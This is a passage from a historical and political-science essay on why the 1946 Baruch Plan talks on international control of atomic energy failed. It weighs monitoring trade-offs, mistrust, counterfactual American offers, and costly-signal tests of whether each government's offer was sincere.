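In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem with one state that might arm in secret and another that wants to stop it. In each round of bargaining, the monitoring state offers to settle their disputes, starts a war or starts an arms race. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to spend money on secret arming, which may fail. In a deal, the monitoring state offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it catches the other cheating.

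Such a deal has to meet two requirements:

- *Transparency*: Monitoring must make detection likely enough that cheating is not worth the risk. This sets a minimum level of openness.
- *Security*: Monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum.

If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of openness will work. In another invented example, inspectors might need a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation to deter it, but the access needed for anything above 50 per cent would reveal enough to make an attack tempting. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one state would then make the inspected state fear attack.

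In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states could always make a deal if monitoring revealed cheating and nothing else, however tempted one of them was to arm. A state caught cheating immediately would gain no head start, so neither state would need to trust the other. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had a similar aim when they proposed treating any national plant for making nuclear explosive material as proof of a violation.

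Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the Baruch Plan, but several conditions that make their trade-off severe were present in 1946. The Americans had no agents in the Soviet Union and no satellites, so they could learn little without Soviet permission. The Soviet government controlled the press and ran the factories, which meant inspectors would come across many other secrets. The aim of having no bombs made the trade-off more severe. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody else has any.

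One of their comparisons favours the American plan. Plants that make nuclear explosive are large, few and slow, but a small team can turn the material into weapons quickly, possibly at an ordinary military base. A ban on national production therefore needs less intrusive inspection than a ban on weapons alone. Gromyko's treaty left the plants in national hands, so enforcing it seriously might have meant searching more Soviet military sites than Baruch's Authority would have needed to.

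The Authority might also have eased the trade-off by acting as a neutral monitor that told governments only whether a country was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this can work if both sides trust the monitor to be impartial and to keep out spies. They note that the United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s. Moscow had reason for similar worries in 1946, because most people with experience running atomic plants had worked on the American bomb, although Baruch wanted to recruit the Authority's staff for "proven competence" and, as far as possible, internationally.

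Iraq also shows why a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of a plan to cheat. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing visits to his palaces and security offices because inspectors there could have helped his enemies overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Unlike Iraq, the Soviet Union did have a bomb project to hide, but it would have had reasons to keep inspectors out even without one.

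In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman give evidence that both governments later understood the problem. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. It thought the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union from what inspectors learned incidentally, such as the state of the economy or the quality of weapons, because Soviet society was so closed. But on atomic research, it thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection.

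In 1959 the Soviet government told the United Nations that inspectors might gather information harmful to a country's security while disarmament was incomplete, and suggested that inspection should become more intrusive as disarmament advanced. In 1963 an American government paper concluded that Moscow worried mainly that inspectors would find targets, and secondarily that they would become a rival authority on Soviet soil. Blackett had stressed the military danger and Shils the domestic one, and the trade-off is severe for a government that fears either.

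All these documents date from after 1949, when both countries had bombs and more military secrets to protect. They make it plausible that Soviet officials already thought this way in 1946, but they don't prove it.

### Was the mistrust justified?

Jervis doubted that the Cold War as a whole was a security dilemma. He thought that a state's conduct alone could seldom settle the question, since greed and fear can produce the same hostile acts. Historians therefore need to look in the archives for signs that each government feared exploitation, regretted the conflict and would have settled for the status quo. He also warned that the security-dilemma explanation is attractive for the wrong reasons, because it blames no one.

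The American papers from 1946 fit this test fairly well. Baruch's staff and the officers who met them in August worried constantly about disarming too soon, and in November Acheson still hoped for some accommodation. The published Soviet cables fit it less well because they show little sign of fear or regret, but they cover only a few weeks.

Jervis had other reasons for doubt about Stalin. Stalin tried to expand Soviet influence in northern Iran, Turkey and Korea, and held back mainly where he expected strong Western resistance. He treated rivals as mortal threats, and he needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. Jervis also cites Maxim Litvinov, a veteran Soviet diplomat, who privately told an American correspondent in 1946 that Moscow would answer Western concessions with further demands. Litvinov knew the system well but had lost most of his influence by then, so his remark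 was an informed opinion rather than a report of Stalin's plans.

Jervis thought the Americans could have done more to calm Soviet fears of their monopoly, but found it "hard to imagine any reasonable efforts" that would have persuaded Moscow to do without its own bomb. He asked how Stalin "of all people" could feel secure while capitalists knew how to build atomic bombs and communists did not. The Americans would have kept that knowledge even if they had destroyed their bombs. Soviet spies had narrowed the gap in knowledge by 1946, but the Americans had built and run the plants and could presumably have rebuilt their stock much sooner than the Soviet Union could have made its first bomb.

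Jervis calls a security dilemma "deep" when both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but what each needs to feel safe leaves the other unsafe. Better communication or a friendlier offer would not help much. If Stalin could feel safe only with a bomb, and the Americans only if he had none, there was no opportunity for the two governments to miss in 1946. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls reading Jervis's article three or four times before he realised that Jervis was arguing that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War. He asked Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not.

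Andrew Kydd made a more direct case against Moscow in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, as in the worked example. Kydd argued that most of the mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy, whereas many writers had described two governments that were willing to compromise but could not trust each other. He based this partly on the general argument that trustworthy states can usually find a way to reassure each other, so a long conflict is evidence that at least one side is untrustworthy.

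This inference is reasonable when drawn from forty years of Cold War, but weaker when drawn from six months of talks in New York. The two governments had little time to reassure each other in 1946, and the most reassuring steps, such as giving up the bombs or opening the country, were also the most dangerous. The inference also does not show which state was untrustworthy. To argue that it was the Soviet Union, Kydd needs separate evidence about Soviet conduct, and a revisionist would look for similar evidence about the Americans. As Jervis notes, nothing in the Soviet archives can refute a claim about American motives.

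Even if Kydd is right about Moscow and American mistrust was justified, the American terms could still have been badly designed. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that states can control an untrustworthy rival's arms if monitors can catch it cheating without exposing too much else.

### Stalin's preferences

The calculation above assumed that both governments preferred control to cheating. Suppose that Stalin valued joint control at 1.5 instead of 3, perhaps because he wanted the prestige of a bomb or would never have felt safe without one. Cheating on a cooperative United States, worth 2 to him, would then have been better than cooperating, and so would racing against an uncooperative one. No amount of trust in Washington, and no fairer order of stages, would have changed his choice. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues, about more recent talks,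 that negotiators can usefully work on enforcement only once both sides are seriously open to a deal.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of 1946 "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. They point to clashing expectations and interests as well as mistrust. If they are right, Baruch's stages may have been enough to prevent an agreement, but other causes could have prevented one anyway.

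Stalin would have rejected Baruch's stages if he wanted control but feared betrayal, and also if he wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. Gromyko could have given the same speeches in either case. The published Soviet records show that Stalin wanted the American bombs banned, but not whether he would have given up his own project in return. To find out, the Americans would have had to offer terms that protected Stalin if they cheated and still stopped him from cheating, and they never made such an offer.

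## Whether any other American offer could have succeeded

The United States made one formal offer in 1946, so the claim that different terms would have succeeded is a counterfactual and cannot be tested directly. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the episode is a single observation, in which one large shock might have changed the result, so the failure of the talks is weak evidence that they had to fail. Historians can still judge some counterfactuals more plausible than others, because they know a good deal about what people wanted at the time and what they were free to do.

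### What makes a counterfactual useful

A useful counterfactual changes one thing and leaves everything else as it was. The change must also have been possible at the time, meaning that someone with influence proposed it and the person in charge could have agreed. A historian who supposes that Truman had spy satellites can easily imagine an agreement, but that doesn't show whether one was possible in 1946.

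For another American offer to succeed, Stalin had to accept it, the Senate had to consent to it, and the agreement had to last. The chance of all three happening is much lower than the chance of any one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Stalin had a 40 per cent chance of accepting an offer, the Senate had a 50 per cent chance of approving what he accepted, and the resulting treaty had a 50 per cent chance of lasting ten years. The offer's overall chance of success would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 per cent.

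The numbers also depend on one another. A change to the offer that makes Stalin more likely to accept will often make the Senate less likely to consent, so a historian who raises one number may have to lower another.

The Senate was itself a serious obstacle. Thirty-three of its ninety-six members could block a treaty if everyone voted. The elections of November 1946 gave the Republicans fifty-one seats, so from January 1947 a treaty would have needed at least nineteen Republican votes, even with the support of every Democrat.

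### Bohr's early disclosure

Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August to argue for telling Moscow about the bomb project. In Zaidi and Dafoe's summary of his July 1944 memorandum, Bohr wanted a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". He did not specify how inspection would work, what would happen to existing plants or in what order the steps would come, so he was proposing talks rather than specific terms.

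Roosevelt could have started that conversation, but Churchill firmly opposed it. According to the Department of Energy history, Churchill had warned Vannevar Bush that without Anglo-American cooperation "Germany or Russia might win the race" for a weapon they could use for blackmail. Roosevelt sided with Churchill in September 1944. Bush complained in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt seemed to have settled post-war atomic relations with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied the subject. He thought Roosevelt had considered the matter "only part way through".

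Bohr had more success with the President's advisers. The Arms Control Association credits him with persuading Bush and James Conant that secrecy should give way to international control. On 30 September they advised Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing the science with everyone, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections. These influential advisers supported something like Bohr's idea, but only the President could act on it, and he had just agreed to the opposite.

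Disclosure would not have told Stalin much about the bomb, since his spies had already reported on the project. Hillsdale College's *Atomic Special Relationship* suggests that Roosevelt knew this and feared that telling Stalin but refusing to share the details would make him more suspicious. Churchill imagined Stalin thanking him politely and asking to send over an expert the next morning. This is a good objection to disclosure alone, but a weaker one if the Allies had also had something to offer.

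The best argument for Bohr is that Stalin would have had less to give up in 1944, when his atomic project was small and Hiroshima had not yet shown what the bomb could do. An early approach would also have removed his grievance that his allies had built the weapon behind his back, which might have made later talks less bitter. But Stalin would still have seen Hiroshima, and we have no reason to think that a friendly conversation a year earlier would have kept him from ordering a crash programme afterwards.

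Some writers believe Roosevelt would have come to accept Bohr's view had he lived. McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that Roosevelt would have "made the matter his own most pressing business". James Chace quotes this judgment with approval in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996). Bundy's judgment is hard to reconcile with what Roosevelt did in 1944. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko go further and argue that Truman was at first more inclined to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

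### Stimson's direct approach

Truman received a more definite proposal within a few weeks of Hiroshima. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, recommended going directly to the Soviet Union, after talking to the British, with an offer that might include these terms:

- The three countries would stop making and improving atomic bombs.
- The United States would impound the bombs it had.
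- None of the three would use a bomb in war unless all of them agreed.
- They would share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of later atomic research.

Under Stimson's proposal, France and China could join later, and the United Nations after that. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a large group of nations, many of them small, and that "loose debates" at a conference would put them off.

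This alternative was a more realistic possibility than Bohr's. Truman went through the memorandum with Stimson on 12 September and told him that "we must take Russia into our confidence". He raised the subject with the cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office.

Chace describes a muddled cabinet discussion. Stimson wanted to share basic science, not the bomb's design, because he thought the science would soon be known anyway ("the secret will give itself away"). But the cabinet spent much of its time on whether to "give" the Soviets the bomb, which he had not proposed. Navy Secretary James Forrestal called the knowledge "the property of the American people" and doubted that Moscow could be trusted. Acheson, standing in for Byrnes, supported Stimson and later called the discussion "unworthy of the subject".

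The next day newspapers reported that Henry Wallace wanted to reveal the secret to the Soviet Union. Senator Connally, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, responded by demanding "complete secrecy".

Truman asked the participants to write down their views. Acheson wrote that the joint British, Canadian and American project must look to Moscow like "unanswerable evidence of an Anglo-American combination against them". He wanted to approach the Soviets soon, but only after explaining the aim to Congress. Patterson agreed completely with Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He relied on expert advice that the Soviet Union could build a bomb without help in four to twenty years, and pointed out that Stimson was not suggesting revealing how to make atomic weapons.

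The acting heads of the State and War Departments both gave Truman written support for a direct approach, but on 3 October he told Congress that he would talk to Britain and Canada first. By mid-November the three governments had agreed to take the subject to the United Nations, a step Stimson had advised against.

Some of Stimson's terms would have appealed to Stalin. They treated the Soviet Union as one of three great powers and gave him a veto over any American use of the bomb. The memorandum did not provide for inspection, so no foreign inspectors would have entered his country. In return, he would have had to stop a project he had put on an emergency footing three weeks earlier, while the Americans kept their plants, their know-how and their bombs, though the bombs would have been locked away. Stalin's safest course was probably to sign and keep working on a bomb in secret.

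Stimson admitted that his approach might help the Soviets produce bombs "a little sooner" and that the United States would be "gambling on their good faith". He thought this a smaller danger than ruining relations with Moscow by negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". If he was right about the relative dangers, the approach was worth trying even if it was unlikely to succeed. Chace makes the more ambitious claim that the two governments "might well have reached an agreement" if Truman had followed Stimson. The memorandum is much weaker evidence for that claim.

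The lack of inspection would also have hurt the plan in the Senate. Senators who were unhappy about releasing scientific information would hardly have welcomed a pact that halted American production, relied on Stalin's word and let him forbid the use of American bombs. A treaty negotiated that autumn might have reached them in February 1946, just as the Canadian police were arresting people suspected of spying for the Soviets. Even if the Senate had approved the treaty by then, the first discovery of a Soviet atomic plant would probably have ended it.

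### Flexible stages at Moscow

Byrnes went to Moscow in December 1945 with a plan that differed almost entirely from Stimson's. It came from a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, who had revised a draft by Bush. Bush wanted nations to open their laboratories first, then exchange practical information under inspection, and finally give up military uses. Each step depended on the success of the previous one. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Cohen and Pasvolsky's main change was to let nations begin one step before they had finished another.

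Byrnes left key passages on the stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow. Truman was annoyed and made him restore them, and the final communiqué had the stages follow in order. If the ministers had kept Byrnes's original version, the 1946 talks might have begun with more room to bargain over the sequence.

We can learn very little about Stalin from this change. Molotov agreed to nearly everything in the American proposal, and since Stalin's government accepted strict stages, it would presumably have accepted looser ones. Either way, it was agreeing only to a commission that could recommend terms but not impose them.

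The episode is better evidence about the Senate. TIME's *International Safety in a Package* reports that leading senators had warned Byrnes before he left that his staged plan would release too much information before there were real safeguards. They wanted inspection and control together from the beginning. But in the magazine's list of the stages, effective inspection came last, after the elimination of atomic weapons.

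When the communiqué came out, Senator Vandenberg went to the White House to protest. Truman promised him that the United States would release no atomic secrets until a full security system was in effect. The State Department also assured him that the four stages were really simultaneous, which TIME found hard to reconcile with the text. Vandenberg had described the agreement to his wife as "one more American giveaway". According to Chace, Acheson calmed him by suggesting that anything decided in Moscow be "subject to congressional approval", a formula Vandenberg could present as his own.

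Depending on who set the pace, flexible stages might have pleased these senators by letting inspection start early or alarmed them by letting disclosure run ahead of inspection. Vandenberg's protest shows that the Senate's resistance was already strong before the Acheson–Lilienthal Report appeared, and that Truman gave way to it quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Byrnes could have spent more time preparing Congress. That would probably have spared him a quarrel, but I doubt it would have changed what the senators wanted.

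### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report without Baruch's changes

Many people who blame Baruch assume that Moscow might have accepted the original report. Chace calls Baruch's two main additions, swift punishment and the exception to the veto, "fatal". Truman later told Acheson that appointing Baruch was "the worst mistake I have ever made".

Truman could certainly have chosen another negotiator or told Baruch to present the Acheson-Lilienthal report as it stood, but most of what Moscow attacked was already in the report. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, focused its first detailed criticism of the Baruch Plan on the stages, asking why the Americans should be allowed to go on making bombs during most of the process. Acheson's committee had itself declined to say when they would stop. Gromyko's later complaint about foreign management of Soviet industry also applied to the consultants' central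 idea. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, the physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be "in reality, probably… American", and he would have had the same worry about the Authority without Baruch.

The report did offer the Soviet Union one protection. The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no great power would be left without any if the system collapsed. This would have given Stalin some insurance once the plants were built, but none in the early years, when all the existing plants were in the United States.

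The consultants also made a technical mistake that would have threatened the system later. They believed that the Authority could "denature" atomic fuel, treating it so that nations could use it in power stations but not in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is impossible. If the Authority had handed out such fuel widely, it would eventually have had to admit that the supposedly safe plants were dangerous, and then either take them over or inspect them much more closely.

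Losing Baruch would have done more harm than good in the Senate. Truman had picked him for his standing with conservatives, and the plan's punishments for violations reassured people who disliked relying on Soviet promises. Removing the punishments would have made the plan a little easier for Stalin to accept but noticeably harder for Senator Vandenberg to support.

Chace himself writes that any plan "may well have been doomed" once Truman agreed in November 1945 to use the United Nations. If so, Baruch cannot have ruined its chances seven months later. Chace's description of Baruch as the last obstacle is probably easier to defend, but it leaves open how much difference removing him would have made.

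### A ban first, with inspection to follow

The Americans could also have accepted Gromyko's proposal to ban the bomb before settling the system of control. Stalin was more likely to accept this than any other alternative, because his own delegate had proposed it and he treated the ban as the essential point in his private cables.

It had almost no chance in Washington, where policymakers were relying on the bomb to make up for the armies they were sending home from Europe. General Groves thought the country should keep the bomb until the world had an enforceable ban on war. Vandenberg had already objected to releasing even information before safeguards existed.

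As a compromise, the two governments could have signed the ban at once but agreed to destroy the bombs on a fixed date after inspectors had begun work in both countries. This would have given Stalin the principle he wanted and the Americans some protection. In the autumn of 1948 Soviet delegates proposed that a ban and a control treaty take effect together, but by then the Berlin blockade had begun and the Western governments paid little attention.

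No American official seems to have put such a compromise to Moscow in 1946, so nobody learned how Stalin would have answered. The terms of inspection would still have caused trouble. Stalin was prepared to approve permanent control of the ban, but he wanted rules the Soviet Union could veto. A fixed date for destroying the bombs would have meant little to the Senate if Moscow could delay the inspectors until that date.

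### Optimists, pessimists and overdetermination

Chace and Bundy are the optimists in this dispute. Neither was wholly detached, since Bundy had helped Stimson write his memoirs and Chace later wrote a biography of Acheson. Their best evidence concerns American choices. Chace shows that senior officials proposed a direct approach, that Truman was briefly attracted to it, and that it failed partly because of accidents such as Stimson's retirement and a misleading newspaper story. Bundy described Truman as "not an initiator but a chooser", who might have chosen differently if someone had pressed him harder.

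All this supports the claim that the American offer could have been different, but it is much weaker evidence of how the Soviets would have answered. Chace accepts that Stalin was determined to have the bomb as long as the Americans had it, but argues that "this does not mean that his views could not have been changed". That is true, but it is only a reason not to rule out success.

Barton Bernstein, one of the pessimists, argued that neither government would take the risks the other required, and the alternatives above fit that view rather well. Stimson's plan would have required the Americans to trust Stalin without inspection, and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report would have required Stalin to open his country while the Americans kept their bombs. But Bernstein was describing what these particular governments were willing to do, and leaders with a different attitude to risk might have acted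 otherwise.

Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic still. They call the failure overdetermined and think that better-informed, clearer policymaking would probably not have prevented it. In their view, success needed a much larger change in circumstances, and they suggest five:

- The Soviet Union might have settled for a junior position in the world.
- The two countries' interests might have clashed less in Europe and Asia.
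- They might have been equal in both atomic and conventional strength, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
- Their leaders might have been far more worried about a long arms race.
- The United States might have stopped the Soviet project by force or coercion.

The last of these would have been a way to prevent a Soviet bomb without an agreement. The others help explain the failure more than they point to a missed opportunity, because no American negotiator could have brought them about by changing the offer. The 1972 arms agreements give some support to the point about equality, since they came only when the two nuclear forces were roughly equal.

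The historian Vladislav Zubok has suggested that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". This scenario changes only one event, and a man in his late sixties could easily have died then, but Truman had no control over it. The likely successors included Molotov, who defended Soviet interests stubbornly, and Beria, who was running the bomb project. After Stalin did die, in 1953, his successors eased relations with the West in several ways but kept building nuclear weapons.

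Strictly speaking, a failure is overdetermined only if at least two of its causes were each enough to produce it. Stalin's determination to have a bomb may have been enough, and the Senate's refusal to disarm without inspection may have been too. Showing that every cause on Zaidi and Dafoe's list was sufficient is harder, and they say that the causes were interrelated. For example, fear of the Soviet Union made American officials value the bomb more and made senators more cautious. A change in Soviet conduct large enough to reduce that fear might have removed several obstacles together.

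Their verdict is therefore strongest as a claim about American terms. No single change to the offer would have satisfied both Stalin and the Senate, because terms that reassured one alarmed the other.

### A smaller deal

All the plans discussed so far, except Bohr's, were meant to keep the Soviet Union from building atomic bombs. A government with more modest aims could have sought to halt production, halt tests or limit the number of bombs.

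American officials did consider stopping bomb production. In November 1945 Byrnes asked Bush and Groves what the country would do with its bombs while it negotiated. According to the Department of Energy history, they answered that work would continue for the time being, but when the talks reached a suitable point, the President could announce that the United States would make no more bombs. The country could store the explosive material in bars for later use in power plants, and inspectors could eventually check that nobody had diverted it. Bush and Groves saw this as partial proof of American goodwill.

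Truman could have halted bomb production without the Senate's consent, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the President to approve production each year, and he could have resumed it if the talks failed. A halt would also have answered *Pravda*'s complaint. American military planners would have objected strongly because the United States had so few bombs. Still, a halt of a few months would have sacrificed fairly little, and it would have tested whether Franklin Lindsay, Baruch's aide, was right that it would not win Soviet consent to inspection.

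A halt by both countries would have been much less attractive to Stalin. The Soviet Union had not yet made any material for a bomb, so a halt would have left the United States with several bombs and the Soviet Union with none. It would also have required inspectors to check whether the Soviets were complying.

A ban on tests would have been similarly unequal, because the Americans had tested their bomb and the Soviets had not. Truman could have cancelled the July 1946 tests at Bikini as a gesture, again without asking the Senate. A treaty would have been harder to enforce, because the United States had no system for detecting distant explosions. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, many policymakers were so sure of the American lead that they opposed developing such a system.

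By September 1949 the Americans could detect a Soviet atomic test from outside the country, which made a limited agreement more practical. In October two physicists on a government advisory committee, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody had yet built. They thought outsiders could probably detect a test of one. The pledge would have left both countries with their atomic bombs and required no inspectors on Soviet soil. Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 without proposing the pledge to Moscow. An essay in The New York Review of Books stresses that there had been "no public discussion at all". We do not know how Stalin would have responded, but the pledge would have required much less of him than any offer made in 1946.

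Chace suggests that Roosevelt might have explored a limited deal earlier, under which only the great powers could make atomic bombs, with a fixed number for each. Chace admits that this would have been "a very hard sell" after so much talk of collective security.

Zaidi and Dafoe's verdict does not necessarily rule out an offer that let both countries keep some bombs, because several of the causes of failure they identify would have mattered less. Stalin could have had his bomb, the Americans could have kept a deterrent, and inspectors would have had an easier task than under a total ban. But the two governments would still have mistrusted each other and needed some way to count each other's bombs.

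A cap also does badly on the requirement that the change must have been available at the time. Chace does not name any official who proposed it to Truman, and it would have required the United States to grant the Soviet Union a right to atomic weapons while only the Americans had them. Senators who believed Groves's estimates that Moscow would need many years to build a bomb would have had little reason to vote for a treaty that allowed it one sooner.

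## How to tell a sincere offer from a propaganda offer

Better American terms could have helped only if the people offering them wanted an agreement. In 1946 each government accused the other of making its proposal for show, and historians have since made both charges. To judge these charges, we need to define sincerity and find a way to recognise it in governments that had good reason to appear sincere whether or not they were.

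### What sincerity requires

An offer is sincere if the government making it would rather see it accepted than refused. Acceptance here means that both sides carry out the deal, so a government that wants a signature only to cheat is not making a sincere offer.

By this definition, a sincere offer can be unfair or badly designed. Someone who offers a tenth of what a house is worth would be delighted if the owner accepted, so the offer is sincere. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants believed in their plan, although it relied on a kind of harmless atomic fuel that nobody can make.

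A sincere offer can also be useful as propaganda. Suppose a government values acceptance at 5 and a refusal that embarrasses its rival at 3. Its offer is sincere, but it gains only 2 more from acceptance than from refusal, so it will not make concessions worth more than 2 to have the offer accepted. If a quarrel elsewhere raises the value of embarrassing the rival from 3 to 6, the government will prefer a refusal, and the same offer becomes propaganda. Something like this may have happened to Truman. Zaidi and Dafoe think he was interested enough in early 1946 to put a proposal before the United Nations, but lost interest by the middle of the year, when he decided that concessions were no answer to Soviet conduct abroad.

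A government can also make a sincere offer while preferring no deal to a worse one. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, most historians think Baruch's team preferred failure to softer terms. That made them stubborn, but they would have been insincere only if they had preferred failure even to their own plan.

Two governments may both make sincere offers and still have no terms that both would accept. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, defines a missed opportunity as a situation in which both parties would have preferred at least one alternative to no agreement. In 1946 each government may have preferred its own plan to no agreement, and no agreement to the other's plan. Both offers would then have been sincere, but the governments would have missed an opportunity only if both preferred some other set of terms to no agreement.

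Propaganda offers often have a recognisable form. In *The diplomacy of disarmament*, Nogee (1960) argued that every disarmament plan since 1945 had combined popular proposals with a "joker", at least one feature that the other side "could not possibly accept". The joker in the Soviet offer of 1946 was a ban on atomic weapons without workable controls, and in the American offer it was the end of the veto over punishments.

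However, the presence of a joker does not show why it was included. Nogee allowed that some jokers were bargaining points and that others were left over from unsettled disputes within a government. He saw no need to question the sincerity of the Baruch Plan, because its adoption would have served American interests well. Under the plan, the Soviet Union could never have done the research needed for a bomb, while the Americans would have kept their knowledge in case they needed it.

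### Signals that a propagandist would avoid

A propagandist can make the same speeches as a sincere leader, so observers have to look for acts that would require a propagandist to give up too much. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that the act must be a sacrifice for a dishonest sender, but not necessarily for an honest one.

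A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If 100 of 200 leaders are sincere and the other 100 are propagandists, an observer who knows nothing else about one of them starts at even odds that the leader is sincere.

- *A cheap act*: A sincere leader takes it with probability 0.8 and a propagandist with probability 0.7. We would expect 80 sincere leaders and 70 propagandists to take it. The chance that a leader who does so is sincere is 80/150, or about 0.53.
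- *A costly act*: The probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05, so 50 sincere leaders and 5 propagandists take it. The chance of sincerity is now 50/55, or about 0.91.

The act that requires a large sacrifice is much better evidence of sincerity than the act that requires little. Fewer sincere leaders make the large sacrifice, but a sincere leader is ten times as likely to make it as a propagandist. For the act that requires little sacrifice, the ratio is only 8 to 7, so even five such acts, each giving independent evidence, would raise the observer's belief that the leader is sincere only to about 0.66.

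An observer learns less when a leader makes no sacrifice. In this example, 50 sincere leaders and 95 propagandists make none, so the chance that such a leader is sincere is still 50/145, or about 0.34.

Nogee gives a good example of an act that required little sacrifice. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. It had just finished a series of them, and the Americans were about to begin one in Nevada. A government with no immediate need to test could make this announcement whether or not it wanted a treaty.

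In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal credible. They can tie their hands by making a commitment that their own public will punish them for breaking, or sink costs by paying for something in advance. Tying hands appeals to an honest leader, who intends to keep the commitment and so expects no punishment. But Yoder argues that it works less well for promises of cooperation than for threats, because voters seldom punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to a rival. It would have worked badly for Truman, since most Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets.

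In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds instalment costs, which a leader commits to bearing over time, and reducible costs, which a leader bears at the start but can recover by carrying out the promise. In his experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. A halt in American bomb production in 1946 would have been roughly a reducible cost. If the treaty came into force, a government that meant to give up its bombs under it would have lost little by stopping production early.

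### How large should a gesture be?

In *Overcoming Mistrust*, Kydd (2000) modelled the common idea that people build trust through small cooperative gestures. Sceptics reply that a hostile state will readily copy a small gesture, while a well-meaning state will be too frightened to make a large one. They call this the Goldilocks problem.

In his models of the security dilemma, Kydd argued that there is always some size of gesture that a well-meaning state will risk and a hostile one will not. Both kinds of state lose equally if the other side exploits their cooperation, but only the hostile one also gives up a chance to exploit the other side. If the two states trust each other very little, they can begin with smaller stakes.

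In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them students. They paired the players at random and gave each a "benign" or a "hostile" set of payoffs. A benign player earned most when both cooperated, and a hostile player earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. Anyone whose cooperation was exploited got nothing. Each pair played two rounds, and the first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes.

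At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves. Since about half the players were benign, such a move was only weak evidence that the player was benign. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85 per cent of these moves, but fewer of them were willing to take the risk. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted.

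The players did much worse than Kydd predicted, though. When they knew that their partner had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at middling stakes. Students playing for about a dollar are an imperfect guide to how heads of government behave, but the conditions were unusually favourable to Kydd's theory because the players knew the exact odds and payoffs.

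### Five tests

To apply this reasoning to a real offer, we can look for conduct that would be cheaper for a sincere government than for a propagandist:

- *What does the maker give up first?* A government that gives something up before its rival has done anything loses it if the rival refuses. A propagandist, who expects a refusal, will avoid this.
- *What does it do during the talks?* A sincere government has a reason to pause activities that the agreement would end, especially those that alarm the other side.
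- *How does it answer counter-offers?* A propagandist is in trouble if the rival starts to agree, and will tend to ignore concessions or add conditions.
- *Does it prepare to carry out the deal?* Drafting laws, winning votes and deciding who will run the plants is mostly wasted effort for a government that wants a refusal.
- *What does it say in private?* Officials have less reason to pretend among themselves, though they may still be trying to persuade a colleague or protect their reputations.

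None of these tests is decisive. Each provides evidence only to the extent that a sincere government would probably have acted differently from one making the offer as propaganda.

### American conduct in 1946

The United States offered to give up very little at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little. These terms would have suited a propagandist, but also a sincere government afraid of being cheated.

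The Americans tested two atomic bombs on a fleet of warships at Bikini atoll, on July 1 and July 25, 1946. The navy needed to know whether ships could survive an atomic attack, and planning for the tests had begun before Baruch was involved. But in March Byrnes had told the cabinet that postponing or cancelling the tests would help international relations. Truman delayed them by six weeks, which moved the first one from the middle of May to just after Baruch's speech.

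A president who wanted a treaty could still have let the tests go ahead, so they are weak evidence of insincerity. They are better evidence that Truman gave little weight to reassuring Moscow, because he knew about the diplomatic objection and could have postponed the tests until the autumn.

On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which limited the sharing of information. The Act is poor evidence of his own wishes, because Congress wrote it and was also settling a domestic argument over civilian and military control. Yoder notes that a rival has trouble interpreting such an action because it cannot tell which issue prompted it. The Act also left room for a treaty.

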